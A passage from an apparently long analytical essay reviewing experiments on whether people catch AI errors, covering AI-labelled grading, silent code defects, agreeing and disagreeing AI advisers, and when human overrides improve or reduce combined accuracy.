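The analyst usually works without feedback, as some of Jones and colleagues' participants did. Unless somebody follows up on her memos, she won't find out which of the model's answers were wrong.

### Grades with an AI label

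In the experiments described so far, the AI wrote explanations or argued with people. Simply being told that an answer came from an AI can also affect whether people accept it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave teachers identical student work with a deliberately harsh or lenient score. They told some teachers that the score came from a person and others that it came from an AI, then measured the "grading fairness gap", the distance between the teacher's revised mark and a fair one.

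Silicon Canals, which reports that 1,339 teachers took part, gives the average gaps from the paper.

| Score shown to the teacher | Gap with a human label | Gap with an AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.384 | 1.584 |
| Too lenient | 1.930 | 1.813 |

Teachers therefore corrected harsh scores less when they believed that an AI had given them. For lenient scores, the difference was smaller and went the other way. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* says that the AI label made the gap for harsh scores 22% larger. That figure matches the paper's estimate of a 0.300-point difference, but the averages in the table differ by only 0.200 points, or about 14%. Most of the gap was also there under the human label, so the main problem was that teachers corrected wrong scores too little under either label.

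General trust in AI doesn't explain the result. According to *The harsh verdict gets a pass*, an online article about the experiment, teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague and on average opposed letting AI grade students. Harshness seems to have made the AI look less incompetent. If that is right, people can dislike AI and still leave its errors uncorrected when those errors look like rigour. An analyst might leave a model's unfounded warning about a drug in place because it seems careful.

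### Code that passes its tests

Errors in code should be easier to catch than errors in film trivia, because a programmer can run the code and see what happens. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six short Python tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. In each of two rounds, one piece of code was correct, one failed the supplied tests, and one had a silent defect, which the tests did not detect. Participants were warned in the instructions that code could pass the tests and still be wrong.

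Participants fixed 27.8% of the silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. Between the rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had done. They checked about as often in the second round as in the first, but their checks were better.

| Share of silent-defect tasks | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The person checked beyond the required tests | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| A check addressed a risk specific to the task | 50.0% | 62.9% |
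| A check produced evidence of the defect | 41.7% | 57.1% |
| The person recognised the defect | 30.6% | 54.3% |
| The person fixed it | 27.8% | 51.4% |

One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example from the instructions or asking the agent to "check" its work would probably not have exposed the error. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have exposed it, because the total should be zero. Some people ran a test that revealed a defect but didn't realise what the result meant.

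The improvement is encouraging, but the feedback may have taught people to expect traps in the experiment as much as it taught them to check answers. One participant said the results made them suspect a trap in the questions. Practice may also have helped. The defects varied in difficulty, and people fixed 8% of them in the hardest task and 75% in the easiest.

People's confidence did not indicate whether the code worked. In 79% of the cases where they missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence that the solution met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Missing a defect after the supplied tests had passed was the same kind of omission that the air-traffic controllers made when their warning device failed.

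### Checking in ordinary conversations

Premise 3 is about what people do when no researcher has planted an error. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) examined 368,644 user replies in real chatbot conversations, each to an answer that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. In 28.7% of the replies, the user asked for support or confirmation, or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user went on without visible doubt.

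People may have checked some of these 71.3% of answers in another window, which the records wouldn't show. The records also don't show whether the answers were right, so moving on may often have been sensible. Many of the checks that do appear may have been weak, since a user who asks "Are you sure?" is only asking the same model again. The answers also gave users little help with checking. About 32% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% contained a web address.

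### Whether planted errors exaggerate the problem

The main objection to the experiments is that the AI was wrong far more often than a good model would be.

| Experiment | How often the AI was wrong | What happened when it was |
|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, first experiment | About half the time | 31.5% of answers were right, against 45.8% without AI |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Almost always | 9% of answers were right, against 27% without AI |
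| Jones and colleagues, worst assistant, no feedback | Always, in the first four discussions | It persuaded people 48% of the time |
| Goulas and colleagues | Always | Teachers corrected harsh scores less if they had an AI label |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | In two thirds of tasks | People fixed 39% of silent defects over both rounds |

These figures measure how often people detect errors, not whether using AI leaves them worse off. Shaw and Nave's results suggest that it usually doesn't. In their second experiment, people with no time limit solved 51.9% of the puzzles with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, and 46.9% without a chatbot. The only group they tested that did no better with the chatbot was the one that received money and feedback (63.3% with it, 64.2% without). In the first experiment, a right answer from the chatbot raised accuracy by 25.2 percentage points and a wrong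 one lowered it by 14.3. If people behaved the same way with other chatbots, they would gain from any that was right more than about 36% of the time.

The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that relying on AI makes people less accurate in general. It gives less support to premise 2, that the operator can tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly, and an operator accepts right and wrong answers at the rates in Shaw and Nave's first experiment. She accepts about 88 of the 95 right answers and rejects one of the five wrong ones. Even if she replaces that one with the right answer, she ends with 89 right answers, six fewer than if she had copied the model. People might reject fewer right answers if they knew the model was this good, but they would probably reject fewer wrong ones too.

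It is unclear whether people would catch a larger or smaller share of errors if errors were rarer. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects when the previous task had failed its tests, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failed task and the defect. The second figure comes from just six people, but it fits older research on automation, in which long periods of reliable performance made people less careful. If the same is true of ordinary work, where a model may be right for days at a time, people will miss a larger share of errors than they did in these experiments.

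The participants, however, had little at stake, and many knew little about the subject. An analyst who knows pharmacology, worries about patients and can open the cited paper may well catch more wrong answers.

### Who catches errors

Knowledge of the subject helps people catch an AI's mistakes. In the coding study, beginners in Python fixed 16.7% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced ones 57.1%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. In Rosbach and colleagues' study, more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. But relying less on an AI helps only when it is wrong. When people used GPT-4 to help them judge tutors' replies to students, experienced tutors often overruled its correct suggestions, while people with no tutoring experience followed it more consistently and gained more from it.

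Catching errors is also associated with effort. Programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognised a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the defect, so the difference doesn't prove that longer checking finds more errors. Shaw and Nave found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were less affected by whether the chatbot was right, as were people who scored higher on a short intelligence test. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people who enjoy such thinking also resisted persuasion best.

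Attitudes to AI matter in most of the studies. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow Shaw and Nave's chatbot when it was wrong. *The harsh verdict gets a pass* describes a similar result from *Bias in the Loop*, by Beck, Eckman, Kern and Kreuter, an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggestions for labelling data. Attitude to AI was the best predictor of who missed errors, and sceptics caught more. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), people who accepted more of an AI's biased advice also trusted medical AI more and found the advice more helpful. They answered these questions after the task, so accepting the advice may have increased their trust. The teachers are an exception, since they had a low opinion of AI grading but still under-corrected its harsh scores.

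Of the factors that might help people catch an AI's errors, experience with AI tools has the weakest support. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between how much people had used AI agents and how many silent defects they fixed. The study had 36 participants, so it could have missed a small benefit. Still, an organisation that needs someone to check a model's claims about drugs should probably prefer a person who knows pharmacology to one who uses chatbots every day.

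## What people do when several AI advisers agree or disagree

An operator who consults several AI models instead of one can also see whether they agree. Agreement is usually a helpful clue, but it misleads her when the models share a mistake. How well she judges therefore depends on how strongly she responds to agreement, and on whether she responds any less when the shared answer is wrong.

### One, three or five advisers

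Tsuchiya and Baba tested this with 348 people from a Japanese crowdworking site. Each person made 50 predictions on one of three questions: whether someone had a high income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. They answered each time before and after reading advice from one, three or five AI advisers. Each adviser was right about 70% of the time, and people's first answers were right 64% of the time on average.

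People did better with three advisers than with one on two of the three tasks. On the income task, people with three advisers finished with 73.7% right, against 70.6% for people with one. On the dating task, the medians were 68% and 64%. On the reoffending task, the number of advisers made no significant difference. Five advisers were not significantly better than one on any task.

Tsuchiya and Baba think that close splits explain why five advisers didn't help. When the advisers split four to one, people's final answers were more accurate than their first answers on every task. When the split was three to two, accuracy didn't improve significantly on any task, and on the income task people's confidence fell from 3.79 to 3.17 on a scale from 0 to 6.

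A three-to-two split carries little information if the advisers err independently, because the majority is then right 70% of the time, no more often than a single adviser. The same is true of a two-to-one split, yet people with three advisers did improve after those. Confusion from reading five conflicting opinions is therefore probably part of the reason three-to-two splits didn't help, although there may also have been too few of them to show a small gain.

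### What one dissenter changes

The table covers cases in which a panel of three contradicted a person's first answer. It shows how often people switched when the majority was right, and how often they kept their answer when the majority was wrong.

| Task | Switched to a right answer, panel unanimous | Switched to a right answer, one dissenter | Kept a right answer, panel unanimous | Kept a right answer, one dissenter |
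|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 46% | 21% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 54% | 31% | 42% | 75% |
| Dating | 59% | 37% | 32% | 65% |

On the income task, people whose first answer was right switched to the wrong answer about four times out of five when the whole panel disagreed with them, but two times out of five when one adviser dissented from the panel. Each prediction had two possible answers, so the dissenter always agreed with the person's first answer.

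Having one adviser agree with them helped people keep their wrong answers as well as their right ones. On income, people corrected 90% of their mistakes when the panel was unanimous against them and 46% when one adviser agreed with them. In both cases, the share of wrong answers people corrected and the share of right answers they kept add up to between 91% and 111%, close to the 100% expected if people switched at random. Dissent on the panel made people less willing to switch but did little to help them tell when they should.

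Split advice made people less sure of themselves. On income, their average confidence fell from 3.47 to 3.26 after split advice and rose from 3.90 to 4.41 after unanimous advice.

### People compared with the panel's majority

Participants would have been right more often on all three tasks if they had always copied the majority. When a panel of three contradicted their first answer, their final answer was right in 55% of cases on income, 49% on reoffending and 51% on dating. The rates at which they switched imply that the majority was right in roughly 63%, 76% and 70% of those cases. On income, always copying the majority would have raised overall accuracy from 73.7% to about 76%.

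These estimates are rough because they combine averages over people who faced different numbers of such cases. By the same calculation with five advisers, the majority again does better on reoffending and dating, but the people do better on income, by about 60% to 50%.

The experiment differs from the analyst's situation. The advisers were decision trees, simple programs that reach a prediction through a series of questions about the data, and a language model wrote only their explanations. The advisers could not cite a paper or answer an objection. The participants were crowd workers making predictions about strangers, and unlike the analyst, they could not look up the answer.

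### Evidence or pressure

People may follow a majority of advisers because its agreement is evidence, which is sensible if the advisers are competent and reasonably independent. They may also follow it because disagreeing is uncomfortable, but that discomfort has nothing to do with whether the advisers are right.

Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s are the usual baseline for pressure among people. Participants said aloud which of three lines matched a fourth, after a group of actors had all given the same obviously wrong answer. People almost never made mistakes when they judged the lines alone, but in the group they gave the wrong answer about a third of the time. They conformed far less often if one actor gave the right answer, or if they could write their answers privately. Because they could see the lines, many of those who gave in probably did so to avoid standing out.

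A dissenter had a similar effect in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, though the cause may have been different. Their participants were wrong about a third of the time on their own, so three advisers who agreed gave them a good reason to reconsider. That they gave up a right answer four times out of five therefore isn't evidence that AI panels exert more pressure than Asch's actors did.

Most of the data suggest that people treat agreement among advisers as evidence rather than giving in to social pressure. With several advisers, people rated the pressure they felt at between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6, about the same as with one. Their confidence rose after unanimous advice, which we would not expect if they were giving in against their better judgement. Giving the advisers faces, names and a conversational tone, which might have made disagreement more awkward, changed neither accuracy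 nor how often people followed their advice.

Some participants reported feeling pressure. One wrote that when the panel formed a majority, "I felt I had to go along", and another described treating the advice as a vote. In one of the six groups with several advisers, people who felt more pressure switched more often. In two groups, people who thought the AI was more intelligent switched more often. With that many comparisons, one or two such links could easily be due to chance, so the questionnaire results are inconclusive.

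Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, distinguish compliance, which is going along with others, from conversion, which is a genuine change of belief. They had 127 people discuss factual statements and questions of value in a group chat with three GPT-4o agents. For some people, all three agents opposed their view throughout. For others, one agent opposed it and two supported it. For a third group, the two supporters switched to the opposing side one after the other.

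Lee and Lee (2026) report in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* that people changed their opinions on factual statements fastest and furthest when all the agents disagreed with them. On questions of value, the differences between the groups were smaller and less consistent. This also suggests that people were responding to evidence more than to social pressure. A majority can more easily be evidence about a fact than about a preference, but disagreeing with three agents should be uncomfortable in either case.

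Some participants resisted the unanimous agents because they sounded repetitive or scripted, as if they were coordinating. That is reasonable for someone who counts agreement as evidence only when it is independent, but people who resented being pushed would react in much the same way. When the agents changed sides one by one, some participants became suspicious, but the participants' confidence as a group kept rising and ended higher than that of the group with a single opponent. An operator who watches models debate until they agree could likewise think the evidence is growing, even if no model has found anything new.

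In *The More, the Stronger?*, participants discussed two paintings with either one or five AI agents, and those who talked with five changed their opinions significantly more. This is harder to explain by evidence alone, because there is no right answer about a painting that the agents' agreement could point to. But five agents may offer more observations than one, so the result doesn't prove that people gave in to pressure.

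### Agreement that carries no information

In Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment, unanimous panels were usually more accurate than split ones, so people had reason to trust them more. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) removed that reason in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They had GPT-5.1 judge three times whether each used car was overpriced, using its photographs, its technical details, or both. All 240 participants saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two partial ones. The researchers chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the partial verdicts agreed.

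| What the partial verdicts did | Followed right advice, partial verdicts hidden | Followed right advice, partial verdicts shown | Rejected wrong advice, partial verdicts hidden | Rejected wrong advice, partial verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 70.8% | 80.0% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Disagreed | 68.8% | 69.4% | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When participants saw that the partial verdicts agreed, they followed the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. Seeing disagreement had almost no effect. Agreement raised participants' accuracy a little, but only because the model was right more often than they were.

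The participants' mistake was understandable, because agreement is usually informative outside the laboratory and nobody told them that it wasn't here. The figures for wrong advice also come from only eight cars of each kind. But the experiment shows that people don't need varied or independent sources to be reassured. All three verdicts came from a single model, which could easily have made the same mistake each time.

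In the four versions of the display that Mishra and colleagues tested, participants were right between 61.8% and 66.9% of the time, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had copied the combined AI verdict. They overrode it in 30.5% of cases, and about two thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

### Second opinions

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) studied the smallest panel, one AI and a second opinion. People judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right about 15 of the 20 reviews. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw another person's judgement of each review. They accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers than participants who saw only the AI's advice, but they also rejected more of its right ones, and their overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

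A second experiment, with 516 people, labeled the second opinion as coming from either a person or another AI. The label made little difference. In two of the four groups with second opinions, people were less accurate than those who saw only the first AI's opinion.

In Lu and colleagues' first experiment, a conflicting second opinion made people less likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong, but an agreeing one did not make them more likely to follow it. This is roughly the reverse of the used-car result. The results may differ because the second opinion in Lu and colleagues' experiment came from a separate adviser, giving people an alternative to the AI's answer. In the used-car study, the conflicting verdicts had apparently already been combined into one, and people may have assumed that the model had resolved the conflict.

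The second opinions were also often poor. The least agreeable advisers matched the AI on only 30% of reviews. Since there were two possible answers and the AI was right on 75% of reviews, those advisers were right on at most 55%. People didn't manage to use the good second opinions and ignore the bad ones. Better second opinions might have improved accuracy, so the study doesn't show that second opinions are useless in general.

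In a third experiment, 336 people either saw no second opinions or could request one. On average, having the option still led people to reject more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Those who requested an opinion accepted fewer wrong answers without rejecting more right ones, but only when the second adviser usually agreed with the AI. Because people chose whether to ask, those who asked may have differed from the comparison group in other ways, although the researchers tried to compare similar people.

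An older study used several outputs of one language model, GPT-3.5. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science, then showed them one, two or three passages based on the model's answers. Some passages named the United Kingdom, which was correct, and others named Germany. Sixteen people who had first answered correctly read two or three passages that all named Germany, and 15 switched. Another 16 who had first answered correctly read two passages that named Germany and one that named the United Kingdom, and 11 switched.

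Those groups are small, and many of the right first answers were probably guesses. The final question was also part of a reading test about the passages, so some people may have reported what they had read instead of what they believed. Conflicting passages made people think less of the AI. They also seemed to make people read more carefully, since comprehension improved when two passages conflicted, though it did not improve significantly with three. One participant said the differences "forced me to stop and consider the information".

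### When all four models are wrong

When all four models take a wrong "no" from the same outdated handbook, the analyst sees the same agreement she would see if "no" were true. She may already have the right answer, perhaps because she remembers two patients who bled. If she behaves like the participants in the income task, she will keep that answer about one time in five. The rest of the time she will write the wrong memo, and probably feel more confident than she did before she asked the models.

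The analyst should not simply distrust unanimous panels. Suppose four models agree on 100 questions and are wrong on 9, close to the rate for unanimous answers in Kohli's panel of nine models. Working alone, the analyst would be right on 6 of those 9 and wrong on 30 of the other 91. If she switches to the panel's answer at the same rates as the income participants, she keeps about 1 of her 6 right answers and leaves 3 of her 30 wrong ones uncorrected. She ends with 11 errors, two more than if she had copied the panel. If she switched less often, she would catch more of the panel's errors but also keep more of her own.

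But if she copied the panel, she would catch none of its 9 errors. To do better, she has to reject its answers more often when they are wrong than when they are right, and for that she needs information from outside the models' answers, such as patient records.

An analyst might learn from experience which kinds of question her panel gets wrong, but only if she learns the outcomes, and even then slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people used one simulated AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. As they saw its successes and failures, they revised their estimates of its accuracy only about half as much as the evidence warranted. They also carried their estimates from one task to the next, although the AI's accuracy differed between tasks. An analyst who has seen her panel do well on dosages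 may therefore trust it too much on drug interactions.

She is in a better position if the fourth model answers yes and cites a paper that does report bleeding in patients. If her own first answer was yes, one model now agrees with her, and Tsuchiya and Baba's participants kept a right answer 60% to 75% of the time in that situation. She can also open the cited paper to check whether the dissenting model is right, which the participants couldn't do because their dissenting adviser gave reasons but no source.

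If the analyst first answered that the drugs were safe, the dissenting model has to persuade her against three other models and her own opinion. Tsuchiya and Baba's figures on switching don't cover this case, because they count only switches to the majority's answer. The closest evidence comes from a group in Lee and Lee's experiment that had two agents supporting each person's view and one objecting. On factual statements, people in that group changed their opinions less, and more slowly, than those in the other groups. Some people dismissed the supportive agents as "yes-men" and listened to the objector, particularly when it gave reasons they could check. But with three models agreeing with her, the analyst may see little reason to open the paper.

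## When a person makes the combined answer more accurate

If the analyst does open the paper, she may overrule the panel. Under premise 4 in the argument for trusting her, her answers will then be more accurate than those of the best model or a fixed rule. Whether they are depends on how often the AI is right, how many of its wrong answers she corrects, and how many of its right answers she replaces with wrong ones.

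### The override condition

Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*. "The AI" can be a single model or the majority vote of a panel. The operator turns a share *c* of its wrong answers into right ones, and a share *f* of its right answers into wrong ones. Accuracy then changes by

(1 − *a*)*c* − *af*

so she improves on the AI only if

*f* < *c*(1 − *a*)/*a*

In an earlier example, the analyst corrected 4 of a panel's 10 wrong memos and introduced errors into 5 of its 90 right ones. Her *c* was 40%, and her *f* was 5.6%, above the limit of 4.4%, so she made the panel's memos slightly less accurate overall.

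The table shows the limit for an operator who corrects half of the AI's errors. Half is a good rate, since the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study fixed only 39% of silent defects.

| AI's accuracy | Break-even *f* | Change in accuracy if *f* is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 21% | +11.5 points |
| 80% | 12.5% | +6.0 points |
| 90% | 5.6% | +0.5 points |
| 95% | 2.6% | −2.3 points |
| 99% | 0.5% | −4.5 points |

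As a model improves, the operator has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. If the operator's rates of correcting and spoiling answers stay the same, the operator starts to make the combined answer less accurate once the AI's accuracy passes *c*/(*c* + *f*). With the rates in the table's last column, that happens at 91%. People in Shaw and Nave's first experiment rejected answers at rates that would let them improve only on a chatbot that was right less than about 73% of the time, even if they had replaced every wrong answer they rejected with a right one.

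In practice, the operator's rates will probably change too. A better model's remaining errors may be harder for her to spot, which would lower *c*, but she may also overrule it less often, which would lower *f*. If she never overrules the AI, she has no effect on accuracy.

The relevant *a* is the AI's accuracy on the questions the operator decides, which may be much lower than its overall accuracy. Kohli's panel of nine models was right on 90.9% of its unanimous answers but only 63.1% of its split ones. An operator who corrects half of the errors but makes 10% of the right answers wrong would raise accuracy by about 12 points on the split questions and lower it by about 4.5 points on the unanimous ones. She should decide the split questions and accept the unanimous answers, although this leaves errors shared by all nine models uncorrected.

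The condition also shows how strong her evidence must be. It is equivalent to *c*/*f* > *a*/(1 − *a*), and the right-hand side is 19 when the AI is right 95% of the time. Whatever makes her overrule such an AI must therefore occur more than 19 times as often when the AI is wrong as when it is right. A paper that reports serious bleeding in thirty patients could well meet that standard, but a feeling that the answer sounds too confident almost certainly doesn't.

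### What a perfect choice would gain

When a person chooses between her own answer and the AI's, the most she can add depends on how often each is right when the other is wrong. The opportunity is the share of questions that the person gets right and the AI gets wrong. The risk is the share that the AI gets right and the person gets wrong. An oracle choice is an imaginary selector that picks a right answer whenever either source gives one. Its accuracy is the AI's accuracy plus the opportunity, and its gain over the better source is the smaller of the opportunity and the risk.

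*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured these quantities on 3,957 items. The tasks included deciding whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, and which statements about a culture were true. The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 paid online raters and used the most common answer among three raters as the human answer. The table compares the human answers, given without AI help, with those of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6.

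| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% (opportunity) |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% (risk) | 22.0% |

Sonnet was right on 65.3% of the items and the committees on 62.5%. An oracle that chose the correct answer whenever either gave it would have been right on 78.0%. Always using the committee's answer would have corrected Sonnet on 12.7% of items and replaced its correct answer with a wrong one on 15.5%, for a net loss of 2.8 points.

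If the two sources had erred independently, both would have been wrong on only 13% of items, and the oracle would have reached 87% accuracy. Even so, people's errors correlated less with models' errors (0.41) than Sonnet's errors did with those of Google's Gemini 3 Flash (0.60). The committees were less accurate overall than Gemini, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors on seven of the eight sets of items. An operator who can recognise right answers would therefore gain more from a few human opinions than from a second model.

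Several features of the study make the opportunity look larger than the analyst should expect. Shi, Christ and colleagues kept only tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, and rejected some on which it scored about 96%. On a task where the AI is right 96% of the time, the opportunity cannot exceed 4%. The human answer also came from a committee of three people, and on the questions about culture, committees were right 71.0% of the time, compared with 60.2% for individual raters. A fifth of the items asked which of two replies a user had preferred, which is more a matter of taste than of fact.

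### Choosing the source by rule

One way to try to improve accuracy is to use a fixed rule that chooses between the person's answer and the model's for each question. Shi, Christ and colleagues tested 260 set-ups, mostly with rules based on how confident each source was. On average, the set-ups scored 0.3 points below the better single source, even though the researchers counted only the rule that did best on the test for each set-up.

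Rules that chose between Sonnet's answers and those of unaided committees gained up to 0.9 points over Sonnet on the test items, but always choosing the better answer would have gained 12.1.

The main obstacle is that confidence is a weak guide to who is right. If we pick one of Sonnet's right answers and one of its wrong ones at random, its stated confidence is higher for the right answer about 73% of the time. The figure is 68% for Gemini and 64% for agreement within the human committees, compared with 50% for guessing. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times in 39 cases that the committee got right. A rule that compared confidence kept Sonnet's answer in all 39.

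Shi, Christ and colleagues also had a model read each question and decide whether a person or an AI should answer it, using guidelines from an earlier study. This did no better on average than using the AI alone. The guidelines came from *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), which compared more than 420 online raters with the small model GPT-5-mini. Human majorities were right on 49.9% of test items and the model on 68.9%. The opportunity was 8.9%, and the best rule raised accuracy by 0.4 points. The 952 test items were too few to reliably distinguish so small a gain from chance.

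### Showing people the AI's work

An operator usually sees the AI's answers before she decides. Shi, Christ and colleagues tested two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers with short reasons, in random order and without showing its confidence. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts, filled in those it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

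The table applies the override condition to their results, treating the committee's answer as the final one.

| Committee's help, and the model it is compared with | AI errors corrected (*c*) | Right answers spoiled (*f*) | Break-even *f* | Change from the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, Sonnet | 36.7% | 23.7% | 19.5% | −2.8 points |
| Candidate answers, Sonnet | 20.6% | 16.4% | 10.9% | −3.6 points |
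| None, Gemini | 36.2% | 22.4% | 20.9% | −1.0 points |
| Split task, Gemini | 21.8% | 10.9% | 12.6% | +1.1 points |

Both kinds of assistance were associated with fewer spoiled answers but also far fewer corrections. When Sonnet's candidates were on the screen, the opportunity fell from 12.7% to about 7%, so even an oracle choosing between the two sources would have reached only about 72%.

The last row is an example of complementarity, where a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. The committees that worked with Gemini were right on 64.5% of items, compared with about 63.4% for Gemini alone and 62.5% for unaided committees. But Sonnet alone was right on 65.3%, so an organisation would have done slightly better by switching to Sonnet and using it without a committee.

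Offering people several candidates did little to help them notice that the leading one was wrong. When Sonnet's top choice was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on the deception task and 16% of the time on the task about preferred replies. Splitting the task into parts often left people little to do. On the culture questions, for example, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts.

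This comparison doesn't prove that assistance caused the drop in corrections. The researchers collected the assisted and unassisted judgements in separate studies and could not establish that they had assigned people at random. On two sets of items, the assistants also had no web search, while the models in the comparison did, so some of the advice was worse than the answers that the researchers scored people against.

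Xu and colleagues saw a milder version of the same problem when they showed raters GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers to questions on which it had low confidence. The raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The model alone scored 37.7%, a difference of less than one question on the 122-question test. Raters improved by 17.4 points on questions the model got right and by 5.3 points on those it got wrong, though the smaller gain could have been due to chance.

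AI predictions can also undo strengths that people have when they work alone. In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), researchers describe a study in which they had 450 nursing students and a dozen nurses rate how worrying ten past intensive-care cases were. Unaided nurses found some cases easy that the algorithm struggled with. But when nurses saw its most misleading predictions, they did 96% to 120% worse at telling emergencies from other cases than they did without AI. Its most accurate predictions made them 53% to 67% better. The net effect in a hospital would depend on how often the predictions were misleading.

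### When people are better than the AI

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence, pooling 370 results from 106 experiments. It measures differences in standard deviations to compare tasks with different scoring systems. On average, people working with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better.

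The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people outperformed the AI, but fell 0.54 short of the AI where the AI outperformed people.

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from one experiment, in which the AI was right 73% of the time on each.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
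| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

To raise accuracy on the birds from 73% to 90%, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, and more if they changed any of its right answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI, which is plausible, but they did not test it. The people who judged hotel reviews did little better than guessing, so they had little basis for overruling the AI.

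The comparison with "whichever was better" is a little harsh, because nobody had to pick the better one in advance. The results also varied enormously between experiments. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cautions that most of the systems were classifiers that predate today's language models, so the averages may not apply to current systems. However, the override condition gives a separate reason to expect the same pattern, because a more accurate AI leaves less room for useful corrections.

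A person who is better than the AI won't necessarily gain from working with it. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce results from a published social science paper and look for errors in its code. Some teams used no AI, some used ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to work through ChatGPT without reading the paper or code themselves.

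| Team | Reproduced the results | Major errors found, on average | Minor errors found, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| AI-assisted | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| AI-led | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

The assisted teams found fewer than half as many major errors as the teams without AI, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The differences in minor errors between those teams could easily have been due to chance. People were much better than the AI here, so one would have expected a gain based on Vaccaro and colleagues' average. The assisted teams may have done worse because they spent their time on what ChatGPT raised instead of reading the code closely, but the experiment can't confirm this.

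These teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, so the 37% is weak evidence of what AI can do now. The experiment is more useful for understanding how having an assistant can affect people who are good at a task.

Tasks that people clearly do better than AI are also becoming harder to find. In *CoworkerBench*, Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) tested eleven leading models on simulated workdays and had 54 professionals do the same work. The average AI agent did better than the professionals at everything except discretion, such as knowing what it had no right to promise or share.

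An operator who consults several models can also do worse than the models alone. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), biology novices with access to several models were about four times as accurate as novices who had only the internet, yet the models alone often scored higher than the novices who used them. A comparison of only the two groups of novices would have shown the benefit of using the models but not this shortfall.

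### When a rule combines doctors and models

Mixed groups have done well in medical diagnosis, where Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, combined physicians' answers with those of five language models. They used 2,133 written cases and 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had made without seeing the models' answers. Each physician or model gave one or more possible diagnoses, in order of likelihood. The researchers merged the lists as follows:

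1. Match different names for the same disease.
2. Give each diagnosis a score of 1 divided by its place on the list, so that first place earns 1 and second place earns 1/2.
3. Multiply the score by a weight that reflects how accurate that source was on other cases.
4. Add up the scores and rank the diagnoses by their totals.

Suppose a model lists pneumonia first and a blood clot in the lung second, while a physician lists only the clot. If the model's weight is 0.6 and the physician's is 0.5, pneumonia scores 0.6 and the clot scores 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The clot ranks first, although the model, the more accurate source, listed pneumonia first.

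Adding one physician improved the accuracy of every model and of the panel of all five, even though four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician. When a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, a physician named it 30% to 38% of the time. Physicians and models also rarely made the same mistake. With tens of thousands of possible disorders, agreement on a diagnosis is good evidence that it is correct, as agreement on an answer is in competition mathematics.

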